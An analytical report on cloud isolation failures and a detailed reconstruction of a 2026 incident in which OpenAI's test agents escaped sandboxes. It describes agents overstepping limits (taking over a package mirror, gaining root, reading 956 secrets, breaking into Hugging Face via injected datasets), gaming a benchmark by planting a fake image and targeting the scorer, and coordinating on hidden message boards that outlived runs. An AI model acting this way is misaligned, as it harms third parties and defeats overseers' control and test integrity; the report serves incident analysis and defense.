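Wiz published findings on three AI hosts in 2024, beginning with Hugging Face. The researchers uploaded a private model that ran their code when they queried it. A common default setting on AWS's managed Kubernetes let them obtain the underlying machine's identity from inside the model's container. That identity gave them access to secrets in the cluster, which an attacker might have used to reach other customers' private models. Wiz refers to container escape techniques, but the method it describes did not require a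 flaw in the kernel or the container runtime.

Hugging Face also had a weakness in Spaces, its service for hosting small applications. Running applications were well isolated, but while the platform was building an application, the researchers' code could reach an internal store of container images and read and overwrite other customers' images. An attacker could have used this access to plant code in those customers' applications. Hugging Face said that it had resolved all the issues, but did not say how long they had existed or whether it had looked for earlier abuse. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

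The second host was Replicate, which runs models on request. The researchers' container there had no Kubernetes credentials and no easy way to reach the machine it ran on. But it shared a network with another container that had an open, unencrypted connection to a queue of requests from many customers. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, an attacker could have read other customers' prompts and changed the answers they received. The researchers demonstrated this on a second account of their own. They told Replicate in January 2024, and Wiz says that no customer data was compromised. Plushcap's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, a summary of Replicate's own post, reports that full mitigation took 24 hours. Replicate encrypted its internal traffic and removed some network privileges from model containers.

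SAP, a maker of business software, had the most extensive problems of the three. Its AI Core service trains and runs customers' models. A network filter confined the researchers' container at first, but SAP had not blocked a setting that let them bypass it. Wiz's *SAPwned* reports that several internal services behind the filter required no password. Shared storage held training data and code, sorted by customer, and a software-installation service let the researchers become administrators of the whole cluster. They could then read the credentials customers had stored for their own accounts on AWS, Azure and elsewhere, so an attack could have spread beyond SAP.

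Wiz reported the SAP flaws on 25 January 2024. SAP fixed the first one in mid-February, but Wiz found a way around the fix 12 days later. SAP finished the repairs on 15 May. Wiz says no customer data was compromised. SAP includes Wiz in its list of researchers credited for reporting flaws. Wiz believes stronger protection on the internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident.

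### One key for every Cosmos DB account

The most far-reaching recent case also involved Cosmos DB. Wiz's *CosmosEscape*, published on 30 July 2026, reports that the company's researchers could have read and changed every database on the service. They used an early version of Atlas, Wiz's AI vulnerability researcher, to help them.

Customers can query Cosmos DB in Gremlin, a language for searching networks of connected data. The service turned each Gremlin query into program code and tried to limit what that code could do. The limits were incomplete, and the researchers ran their own code on the gateway, a shared service that processes queries for many customers. The gateway used a signing key to obtain the primary keys it needed to reach customers' databases. The signing key could retrieve the primary key of any account in any region.

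The signing key also gave access to a directory of accounts, where an attacker could have looked up a particular organisation. Customers who had blocked public internet access to their databases had no protection, because the gateway itself enforced that restriction. Microsoft's own services were also at risk, since Teams, Copilot and the login service Entra ID all store data in Cosmos DB.

Wiz reported the flaw on 20 November 2025, and Microsoft blocked the entry point two days later. Replacing the signing key took until July 2026 because the gateway depended on it for normal operation. Microsoft said it had reviewed access logs extensively, found no unauthorised activity apart from the researchers' tests, and concluded that nobody had accessed customer data.

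InfoQ's *Wiz Discloses CosmosEscape, and Practitioners Debate What Customers Could Have Done* (2026) collects reactions from engineers. One pointed out that customers could not have prevented the flaw. Under the shared responsibility model, the usual division of security duties between a cloud provider and its customer, the problem was entirely Microsoft's responsibility. Customers also had to rely on Microsoft's assurance that the repair had worked.

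### What let the researchers reach other customers

| Case | How far the researchers' code got first | What opened the way to other customers | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosDB | Administrator inside its own container | Shared certificates and the cluster's management software | 2 days to switch the feature off |
| Azurescape | Out of the container, onto a virtual machine with no other customers | A management token sent to customers' machines | Not published |
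| Hugging Face | Inside its own container or build job | The machine's identity and a shared image store | Not published |
| Replicate | Administrator inside its own container | A shared request queue | 1 day |
| SAP AI Core | Inside its own container | Internal services without passwords | Almost 4 months |
| CosmosEscape | Onto a gateway shared by many customers | A signing key valid for every account | 2 days to block, about 8 months to remove the key |

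The decisive weakness in these cases was usually a credential, a management service or an internal network that served many customers at once. No hypervisor failed. Only Azurescape depended on a flaw that let code out of a container onto the underlying machine, and even there the virtual machine kept the researchers from reaching other customers until they found the token. CosmosEscape is a partial exception because the restrictions on Gremlin queries were the only barrier between a customer's code and a shared machine, so their failure was serious even before the researchers found the signing key.

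In two later escapes, the damage depended heavily on what the attacker could find on the machine and reach from it. In *Azure Container Instances Escape (EN)*, a researcher writing as groompang (2022) describes breaking out of a container on the Azurescape service in November 2021, after Microsoft had fixed the token problem. Each account still had its own machine, and this time the researcher's team found no way to other customers. Wiz went back to Replicate and did escape from a container there. According to *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, slides by Wiz's Ben Sasson (2025), the host machine held a password for the central request queue, which again exposed customers' prompts and answers.

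Wiz attributes part of the problem to Kubernetes. In a managed service, the software that runs the platform should be separate from the customers' workloads, but Kubernetes connects them through shared interfaces, identities and networks. OpenAI's package mirror had the same kind of weakness inside a single company, because many test runs shared one password.

We can't tell from these six cases how often each layer fails. Wiz found five of them, and its researchers specialise in isolation between customers and keep a list of common Kubernetes mistakes to check for. Hypervisor flaws are also more likely to be published as CVEs in the hypervisor, as the VMware flaws of March 2025 were, than as failures of a particular cloud service. The cases do show that a sound virtual machine is not enough to keep customers apart when the systems around it trust whatever runs inside.

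### How much does the lack of known victims prove?

A sceptic can fairly call all six cases demonstrations. Skilled teams looked for flaws and reported them, the flaws were mostly fixed quickly, and nobody has identified a victim. Leaving the cloud also might not make a customer safer. One engineer quoted by InfoQ argued that most organisations are worse than a large provider at keeping hypervisors up to date.

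Some kinds of abuse would also have been hard to hide. Tzadik said that an attacker with the ChaosDB keys could have encrypted every database within reach, according to MSPoweruser's *Hackers manage to smash Microsoft's Azure Cosmos DB database cluster*. Thousands of companies would have noticed, so large-scale destruction through these flaws probably did not happen.

Undetected copying is harder to rule out, because the evidence against it comes mainly from the providers' logs. Those logs can be convincing. Microsoft (2022) reported that it introduced another flaw in Cosmos DB notebooks on 12 August, fixed it on 6 October, and checked the logs for that whole period. To use the flaw, an attacker would have had to guess a very long random identifier within an hour, and the logs did not show large numbers of guesses.

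The assurance about CosmosEscape is weaker. As InfoQ points out, neither Microsoft nor Wiz has said when the flaw entered the service or what period the log review covered. Someone who uses a stolen primary key also presents the same credential as a legitimate customer, so the theft may appear in the logs as normal use. After ChaosDB, Microsoft advised customers to turn on diagnostic logging and look for unfamiliar network addresses, but this was of little use for the months before a customer turned logging on.

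Some attacks leave no trace in the victim's own records. In 2025 the security researcher Mollema described a flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID that gave access to any organisation's accounts, in *One Token to rule them all*. Requesting the tokens for such an attack generated no logs. The Stack reported that using them to read an organisation's directory generated none on the victim's side either. Microsoft fixed the flaw within three days of Mollema's report, but customers could not have used their own logs to check whether someone had already read their directory this way.

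The public list of vulnerabilities also has gaps. The CVE system can record flaws in a cloud service, even though customers usually have no fix to install. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the official entry for the Entra ID flaw, has the maximum severity score of 10 and a label for services that exist only in the cloud. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-69857* (2026) lists a score of 8.5 for a different Cosmos DB flaw, which received a CVE in September 2026.

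CosmosEscape has no CVE, no severity score and no Microsoft advisory, although Microsoft published advisories about the 2021 and 2022 flaws in the same service. Wiz's reports on the three AI hosts list no CVEs for those companies' own flaws, and Unit 42's report lists none for the token that made Azurescape possible. A tester who judged a compute provider by its CVE record could miss failures like these.

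## How does shared third-party software weaken a test environment?

In 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through JFrog Artifactory, the package mirror that many of the company's training and test runs shared. OpenAI had installed it partly to keep the agents off the internet.

### Why a package mirror is also a bridge

When a container requests a package that the mirror has not stored, the mirror downloads it from the public registry, keeps a copy and sends it to the container. OpenAI also expected the mirror to make installation more reliable.

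To do this job, the mirror has to accept requests from confined machines and make requests to the outside. A firewall can block all of the sandbox's direct outside traffic, but it has to let the mirror's through. The arrangement works only while the mirror contacts nothing except the registries its operator chose. If a request from a sandbox can change the destination, the mirror becomes a relay to other servers. Security engineers call this flaw server-side request forgery, because the attacker gets a server to send a request that they could not send directly.

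JFrog published 43 security advisories for Artifactory between 27 July and 28 August 2026, and six of them concern flaws of this type, which allow unintended outgoing requests. Five of the six each affect only one kind of package or repository. A mirror that serves many programming languages needs separate code to fetch each kind of package, and any of that code may contain a mistake that lets a sandbox choose where the mirror sends a request.

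Like the mirror, a service called WebCache connected some of OpenAI's workloads to the internet, giving them content under central rules. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload used WebCache to create files and a small relay application on Hugging Face, so a service meant for fetching web pages could also send data out.

### From the first file to the shutdown

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, except for the start of the June training run. That date comes from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

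| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to the mirror, the first known case |
| 8 May | An agent tries to reach the internet through the mirror and fails |
| 12–13 May | Agents begin leaving each other notes on the mirror |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the mirror for the first time |
| 11 June | OpenAI starts training a highly persistent model that has access to the mirror |
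| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the mirror |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders advise that the test need not stop |
| 4 July | The mirror stops working under the agents' heavy use |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI discovers the takeover, rebuilds the mirror and reports the flaw to JFrog |
| 7 July | Tests of hacking ability resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
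| 9 July | Agents gain full control of the virtual machine beneath a sandbox |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Agents take over the rebuilt mirror |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests, but agents first gain full control of one of its worker machines |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face break-in and discloses it |

The trouble began in training, before any test of hacking ability. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent tried to make the mirror fetch the files, and the failed attempt left a file behind. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI's narrative starts with these May events, but its closing list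 of events dates the first file from an agent to 20 April.

The later events centred on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. In OpenAI's own tests, no model has ever solved 198 of these tasks, and some may be impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

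After the outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the mirror offline and built a new one. It stopped giving new workloads the old shared credential, blocked the vulnerable parts of the software and limited the kinds of requests agents could make. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new mirror failed. But a few minutes after midnight on 8 July, just under two days after the repair, agents loaded a public bug-tracking page.

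OpenAI could rebuild the mirror more easily than it could undo what its model had learned. The persistent model had trained during the weeks when the old mirror provided a message board and a way onto the internet. OpenAI later found that the model had increasingly learned to probe its surroundings when expected tools were missing, and that training had sometimes rewarded this. It carried out most of the activity in July.

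### One credential for many runs

Agents started the first message board using only the shared credential, without exploiting any flaw. The credential let them create files that other runs could read, though accounts differ on what it was supposed to allow. OpenAI's list of events calls it a reader credential, while JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) mentions "an upload credential left behind".

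Agents also used the credential as a starting point for taking over the mirror. On 26 June they exploited a zero-day in the part of Artifactory that renews access tokens. A faulty signature check let someone with ordinary access obtain administrator rights. The agents then created permanent accounts and installed add-ons that let them run commands on the mirror.

A separate credential for each run would probably not have stopped this takeover, since JFrog describes this kind of flaw as one any ordinary user can exploit. But it would have made the response easier. When all runs share one credential, a log of its use does not show which run was responsible, and responders can't revoke it for one run without cutting off the rest.

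Removing the shared credential did not stop agents from sharing messages either. According to Willison, the second message board used a part of the mirror that required no login. Agents could no longer write notes in files, so they put their messages in folder names. OpenAI's shorter public account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes the board at this stage as "wiped and rebuilt". A tester who gives each run its own password also has to check what the service accepts without one.

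### How separate runs began to work together

OpenAI had meant each ExploitGym agent to work alone in its own sandbox. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of how the agents came to cooperate. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, and they spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Their investigation mostly covers 7 to 13 July. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and could remove confidential information from the published account, but they say that, apart from removals noted in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

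Agents first noticed one another through the mirror's cache, which showed what other runs had downloaded. One agent then started a message board on the evening of 8 July. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

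The board kept information after the run that produced it had ended. An agent could post a credential or a working technique there for agents that started later. Some agents set up automatic messages that would report back after their own runs had ended. On 19 July, agents in a separate run found key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the mirror's cache that anyone could read. They used it to make themselves administrators again, although the new run used a different model.

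It also let agents divide the work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed parts of theirs on to others. Agents with little budget left for their own tasks volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail, because the results would help the other agents. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time.

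A tester who gives each agent its own sandbox may plan for an attacker with one agent's time and knowledge. With a shared store, the attacker may be hundreds of agents, and the first breach of any sandbox can help all of them. Sharing also makes scores unreliable, because they are supposed to measure what one agent can do alone.

The two accounts differ on what the agents wanted. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents' joint work before the attack on Hugging Face was aimed at fooling or tampering with ExploitGym's automatic scorer, and that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents had already found a way to produce the secret strings that count as answers, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. If Wijk and colleagues are right, keeping the answers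 out of reach would not have removed the agents' reason to look outside the test environment.

### The warnings before 19 July

OpenAI had noticed parts of this weeks before Hugging Face was attacked. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged something in the research environment scanning other machines to see which services they offered. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test. They also recognised that agents were using the mirror as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

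By then, agents had controlled the mirror since the previous evening, and they kept control until 5 July. OpenAI does not explain the staff's decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains no reasoning from OpenAI's employees. That reasoning would help most here. A test of hacking ability normally produces activity that looks like an attack, so staff may have seen the alert as a sign that the test was working.

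The information also failed to reach the people who needed it. Responders identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says that more than a week later the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not see its significance. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes these signs as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response".

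Stopping the test on 27 June would not necessarily have protected Hugging Face. It might have exposed the takeover of the mirror eight days sooner, and JFrog would then have heard about the flaw earlier. But agents attacked Hugging Face after OpenAI had closed that flaw, using other weaknesses in the rebuilt mirror. The outage of 4 July had already forced OpenAI to stop the tests and investigate, and it resumed them within three days. To prevent the later attack, OpenAI would have had to treat the first takeover as a reason to doubt the whole test setup, including the agents' access to any shared mirror.

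OpenAI's systems then did not detect the agents' renewed internet access for 11 days. The alert on 19 July concerned unusual requests from accounts connected with the mirror, and OpenAI did not at first link the alert to Hugging Face.

### Two escapes inside OpenAI

The agents made most of their progress by misusing services they could already reach, but agents also made two escapes in the strict sense. In both, agents gained root access, which is full administrative control of a machine.

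The first breakout took place on 9 July, when an agent working on an ExploitGym task escaped its sandbox and gained root on the virtual machine beneath it. A second agent did the same later that night and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, even though it had root access. The agent then got out through Artifactory, a mirror for which the controls made an exception.

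The second escape, on 19 July, started from the mirror. Agents were running code inside one of Artifactory's containers, which shared the Linux kernel of the machine it ran on. The agents found an existing exploit for a publicly known flaw in that kernel, adapted it and gained root on the machine without needing a second flaw.

That machine belonged to a cluster with wide access to OpenAI's other systems. During the day, agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's Kubernetes clusters and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The agents also created network equipment in OpenAI's cloud account that may have exposed a few internal systems to the internet. OpenAI says that none of this contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

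Agents can get far while people investigate an alert. The monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC. Agents read the secrets at 14:43 and gained root on the worker machine at 15:59. Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. The next day they disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

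A shared service needs at least as much protection as the sandboxes it serves. An agent that takes over the mirror gets the mirror's access, which in this case was far greater than an ordinary sandbox's.

### A benchmark image that agents replaced

A container starts from an image, a set of files that includes the container's programs and settings. Test environments often get these images from the same mirror that supplies software packages. From 9 July, agents exploited another zero-day in Artifactory to store their own image under the name of a trusted image from CyberGym, a security benchmark.

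The agents were trying to get OpenAI's system to use their image to start the machine they were supposed to attack. They would then have controlled the target from the beginning and could have completed the task without solving it. OpenAI confirmed that the mirror had stored the false image but found no evidence that any workload downloaded or ran it.

Wijk and colleagues give a similar account. They found that agents had built easier versions of many ExploitGym targets and seemed to have placed them in the mirror's cache. Some agents tried to crash their own targets so that the replacements would start from the altered images. The investigators never saw this work. Both accounts depend on OpenAI's records.

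If the substitution had worked, any test run that requested the trusted image might have received the false one. The agent in that run would have faced a different task from the one the tester intended, and its score would have meant little. Testers usually trust an image because of its name and the server it comes from, and neither would have revealed the change.

### JFrog's account and its fixes

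OpenAI reported the first flaw to JFrog on 6 July, the day after discovering the takeover. JFrog announced fixes on 27 July. It updated the copies of Artifactory that it runs for cloud customers, but customers who run their own copies, including OpenAI, had to install the new version themselves. JFrog, which also sells the hosted alternative, says that self-run copies take more effort to monitor and update.

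JFrog also says that OpenAI had all the fixes in place within two days of "the first security event", but doesn't say which event it means. Agents took over the mirror on 26 June, nine days before OpenAI noticed. The claim could be true if the two days are counted from the discovery on 5 July, but only for flaws that the companies already knew about. Agents were exploiting new ones within days of the rebuild, and fast repairs couldn't prevent this because the agents found the flaws first.

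The table lists the advisories most relevant to test environments. OpenAI's report gives a CVE number only for the image flaw, so the links to the two takeovers are inferred from how closely JFrog's descriptions match OpenAI's.

| Flaw in Artifactory | Type and effect | JFrog's severity rating | Published in 2026 | Connection with the incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-65616 | Faulty signature check that gives an ordinary user administrator rights | High | 27 July | Matches the takeover of 26 June |
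| CVE-2026-65617 | Unsafe handling of package data that may let a user run code on the mirror | High | 27 July | Matches the takeover of 13 July |
| CVE-2026-66384 | Writing of data outside the intended part of the image cache | Medium | 12 August | Agents used it to substitute the benchmark image |
| CVE-2026-82329 | Faulty login check that may give an outsider administrator rights | Critical | 28 August | None known |

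The ratings describe the danger to a typical customer. A tester might rate the image flaw much higher, because it threatens the test results as well as the mirror's security. Customers who installed the version that fixed the flaws announced in July needed a later version to fix the image flaw.

JFrog had published only two advisories in the two years before this series of 43. Many of the new ones affect several older releases, so the flaws had probably been there for some time. According to the news report *Before the Hugging Face Breach*, at least three of the July entries list OpenAI researchers as the reporters.

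Criminals may also target the same software. The Canadian government Cyber Centre's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) cites reports that attackers were exploiting the flaw of 28 August. In September, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added that flaw and two others in Artifactory to its list of vulnerabilities known to be under attack. An out-of-date mirror could therefore be vulnerable to outsiders who can reach it, as well as to the agents under test.

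### Hostile code can also come in

In normal use, a mirror brings outside code into the test environment. Most programs need packages written by other people, called dependencies, to run, and those packages often have dependencies of their own. An attacker who takes over one of these packages can add malicious code to a new version and reach everyone who installs it.

In September 2025, a worm spread through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for credentials. If it found any that allowed publishing on npm, it used them to release infected versions of the developer's other packages. A mirror of the registry that automatically fetches every new release offers little protection against such a worm. The mirror may also keep supplying its copy of an infected package after the registry has removed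 the original.

The damage a hostile package can do depends on where it runs. In a sandbox that holds no valuable credentials, it can do little more than the agent already could. It can do more harm in the harness, which has access to the model and every sandbox. A tester who confines the agent carefully but installs the harness's dependencies without checking them leaves the more valuable target exposed.

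Four months before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran a compromised version of Axios, a widely used software library. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Identifies Security Issue Involving Third-Party Tool Axios* (2026), attackers believed to have links to North Korea compromised the library on 31 March, and an automatic process at OpenAI downloaded and ran the hostile version. That process had access to a certificate that OpenAI used to prove its Mac applications were genuine. OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but it ended support for older versions of the applications.

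Agents can also create this inward risk themselves. For the takeover of 13 July, they attacked the mirror by placing a hostile package on an outside service and having the mirror fetch it over its outgoing connection. The mirror ran their code while processing the package.

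## What happened on Modal's and Hugging Face's shared platforms?

Once OpenAI's agents could reach the internet through the package mirror, they ran code on two platforms that many customers share. On Modal, they took over one customer's application, but the separation between customers held and they did not get into the underlying platform. They still used the Modal container as a base for attacking Hugging Face, where they began with ordinary users' credentials and reached production machines, company secrets and private source code.

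### An open application on Modal

A Modal customer had put a code-evaluation server online under the name of the security benchmark CyberGym. According to Modal, the server compiled and ran code from anyone on the internet without a login.

OpenAI reports that an agent exploited the application to gain root access inside the customer's container. At first, each submission to the server could run only one command, but by the evening of 9 July two agents had a continuous session with full control of the container. Agents used the container as a relay until the campaign ended on 13 July. They contacted other services from it, sent results back through ordinary public websites and shared what they found with other test runs.

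Modal says that, even with root access, the agents stayed within its standard isolation and affected no other customer's workload. OpenAI agrees, but it quotes Modal's assurance and does not describe examining Modal's machines. OpenAI had its own agents' records and reported two escapes inside its own systems, so it would probably have noticed a successful escape at Modal too.

Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Axios and Fortune that the weakness was in a customer's application, but early news reports made the incident sound like a breach of Modal itself. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) described Modal as the second company the agents had hacked, and Fortune (2026) called it the second company affected.

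### Why isolation did not protect outsiders

Isolation between customers limits what a container can do to its host machine and to other customers' containers. It doesn't stop a container from sending a request to an outside website, because that is a normal use of the service and nothing crosses from one customer to another. To stop such a request, someone has to restrict the container's outbound traffic.

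| Control | Whom it mainly protects | State of the application on Modal |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation between customers | Modal and its other customers | Held |
| Login for the application | The customer, and outsiders whom an intruder might attack from its container | Missing, according to Modal |
| Egress restrictions | Outsiders such as Hugging Face | Loose enough for agents to reach many outside services |

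The relay also weakened OpenAI's control over its agents. OpenAI set the network rules for its own sandboxes, but a stranger set them for the container on Modal. An agent that could reach that container could use the container's internet connection to reach other places. A program running there could also have continued after OpenAI stopped the test that started it.

The container initially had no direct connection to Hugging Face's internal systems. Late on 12 July, agents used stolen credentials to connect the container to Hugging Face's private network, then copied source code over that connection. Modal's isolation could not prevent this, because the container was still only sending and receiving network traffic.

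Testers often delete sandboxes after use to remove anything an agent has left behind, but this did not stop the campaign either. According to a Hugging Face passage copied by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, each short-lived environment started from scratch and the attacker rebuilt its tools every time. An agent that can store tools and credentials on outside services loses little when its sandbox is deleted.

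### What Modal's default settings settle

Modal says customers can let visitors into a sandbox without a login, but that this is "never the default". If so, someone had to choose this setting to publish such an open server.

The customer may have deliberately left the server without a login, since a public server for checking benchmark answers has to accept submissions from strangers. Anzenna, a security company, notes that the server also had a way to run arbitrary code that the standard version of CyberGym does not offer. The weakness therefore probably came from a modified copy, and other CyberGym servers would not necessarily have it.

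Modal's remark about defaults concerns incoming connections. In its statement, Modal also advises customers to limit outgoing connections to those the application needs, but it does not give the default for outgoing traffic. That default matters at least as much to outsiders, because if outgoing traffic is open, a customer can create a potential relay just by leaving out the login, without also having to change the outgoing setting. The agents' activity shows that this container could reach the internet, but not whether the customer had changed a setting to allow it.

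We also can't tell from the defaults whether anyone was monitoring the relay. Modal says in its statement that it gives customers monitoring tools, but it doesn't say there whether it or the customer noticed the relay during the four days that agents used it. Whether Modal should have noticed depends on what providers owe outsiders.

### The boundary that failed at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's dataset server, a group of shared production workers, opens datasets that users upload and returns parts of them on request. A worker should only read a dataset, never follow instructions hidden in it. On 11 July, agents uploaded datasets with hidden instructions that made a worker disclose internal information. Later that day, they made a worker run their commands.

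The agents needed only an ordinary user's access to upload the datasets. A day earlier, one of them had found 14 users' access tokens in a public dataset on the platform and posted them on the message board so other agents could use them.

The failure was much more serious because of what the dataset workers could reach. Hugging Face blames unsafe dataset processing, exposed cloud metadata, overly broad access and long-lived credentials. Cloud metadata is information that a rented machine can request about itself, and it often includes temporary credentials. Wiz exploited a similar weakness in 2024, but in the service that ran uploaded models, so the repairs Hugging Face made then may not have covered the dataset workers.

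Both platforms process material from strangers. Modal expects customers to run arbitrary code and confines each customer's code, so taking over the container there gave agents one customer's resources. Hugging Face's workers were designed to process data, and code hidden in that data ran with the workers' own access to company systems. Agents that took over a worker were therefore inside Hugging Face's systems, on a worker that also handled many users' uploads.

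### How far the agents got

The table combines OpenAI's technical report with Hugging Face's findings, as summarised by Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| System | What agents reached | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset workers | Ran code on 41 | None published |
| Machines beneath the workers | Root on at least one | None published |
| Kubernetes clusters | Administrator-level access to one, and a privileged workload of their own in another | Access to the first may have been read-only |
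| Source code | Downloaded four private repositories and proposed a change in one | Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in released software |
| Credentials | Keys for cloud services, code storage, the private network and staff messaging; one stored secret held 136 keys | Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations on stores of credentials and keys |
| Databases | One internal database | No bulk copying found, and no changes from the machines Hugging Face examined |

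OpenAI says the agents went from running code in one worker to administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. But its summary elsewhere mentions administrator-level access to only one connected cluster, and its detailed narrative describes that access as read-only. Agents did create workloads in other clusters, so they could change some of Hugging Face's computing infrastructure. OpenAI does not make clear how many clusters they fully controlled.

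Hugging Face's negative findings cover only what its investigators could examine. As Dubach points out, the lack of bulk copying in the logs does not prove that no data left the company. The finding on released software matters more to people outside the company, because millions of developers could have downloaded a tampered package or model. In its first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face also reported finding no tampering with public models, datasets or applications.

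AI tools that sorted through Hugging Face's security alerts helped it detect the attack. The company closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. After the agents had spread between its clusters over a weekend, it also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked their requests because the logs contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on their own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The attack itself was not hindered in this way, because OpenAI's agents had been running without such filters.

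### What customer content did they reach?

Hugging Face says that agents accessed five customer datasets and some operational records of searches on the dataset server. It found no effect on other customers' models, datasets, applications or packages. Five datasets is a small number for a platform that hosts so much customer material, but that count doesn't include the stolen company credentials and source code.

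According to OpenAI, agents copied some private rows into a public dataset. They also encrypted a 16-megabyte private archive from CyberGym and uploaded it to a public dataset. An agent working from the container on Modal used a forged Hugging Face credential to download a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file from a user's account. Another copy of that file reached OpenAI's test environment through the package mirror.

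These details leave some doubt about the count of five datasets. OpenAI also mentions ten protected rows that an agent read from a model-evaluation dataset, and it does not say which of the private files and rows came from the five. The two companies may be describing the same material at different levels of detail. The public datasets also created a second risk for the material's owners, because other people might have been able to read the unencrypted rows.

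It is also uncertain whether the agents obtained the answers they were looking for. Hugging Face at first described the five datasets as challenge solutions for ExploitGym and CyberGym. In the corrected version, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, it says only that the datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" to the benchmarks. OpenAI said in its first announcement that its models had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. The more cautious wording is a safer basis for judging how well agents can steal answers.

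### Where the accounts differ

The largest disagreement over timing concerns the container on Modal. Hugging Face dates the first root command there to 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI records the first code execution at 08:30 and the first confirmed root access at 11:34, more than seven hours after Hugging Face's time.

Hugging Face's earlier time is more likely to be right, because the company recovered some of the agents' logs from the container itself while stopping the attack. OpenAI's own list of events also shows that an agent shared full instructions for exploiting the application at 03:32, about half an hour before Hugging Face's time. OpenAI may have dated the first activity it could confirm from its own records. An outside organisation that checked its logs only from 08:30 could miss several hours of relevant traffic.

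The accounts also differ on whether the application required a login. Modal and the main text of OpenAI's report describe it as requiring no authentication. But OpenAI's list of events mentions a CyberGym API key (a kind of password for software), and Willison reports that OpenAI's Black Hat talk described a "weak API key". The key may have protected only one part of the server.

Hugging Face's timeline describes a single autonomous agent, but an independent investigation by Wijk and his colleagues, published by Redwood Research, found that about 700 agents attacked the company. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, largely from logs on the relay, and many agents working through one container could easily look like a single attacker. A defender who assumed there was only one agent might expect the attack to end when that agent's run ended.

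Public accounts also give two different lengths for the attack. The recovered activity ran from 9 to 13 July, about four and a half days, but agents were inside Hugging Face's own systems for only about two and a half days. Hugging Face corrected its wording to make this clear.

Hugging Face made its most important corrections on 30 July. It had earlier described the relay as a sandbox on an outside provider's infrastructure, which readers could take to mean that the provider had failed. In the corrected text, Hugging Face says that a user of the provider hosted the relay. It also reports Modal's assurance that its platform and isolation held.

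The same corrections cleared up a misunderstanding about the benchmark. On 29 July, an anonymous source had told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the agents reached infrastructure tied to CyberGym, the project behind ExploitGym. Modal declined to comment on the connection. Hugging Face then explained that an unknown third party had deployed the server and labelled it CyberGym, and that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in running OpenAI's test environment. OpenAI's August report still calls the server a CyberGym application, but the name refers to the software, not its operator.

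The companies' accounts of the discovery are more consistent than they first appear. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but Hugging Face had already stopped the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to the agents only on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among their files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials.

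### How many other organisations did OpenAI notify?

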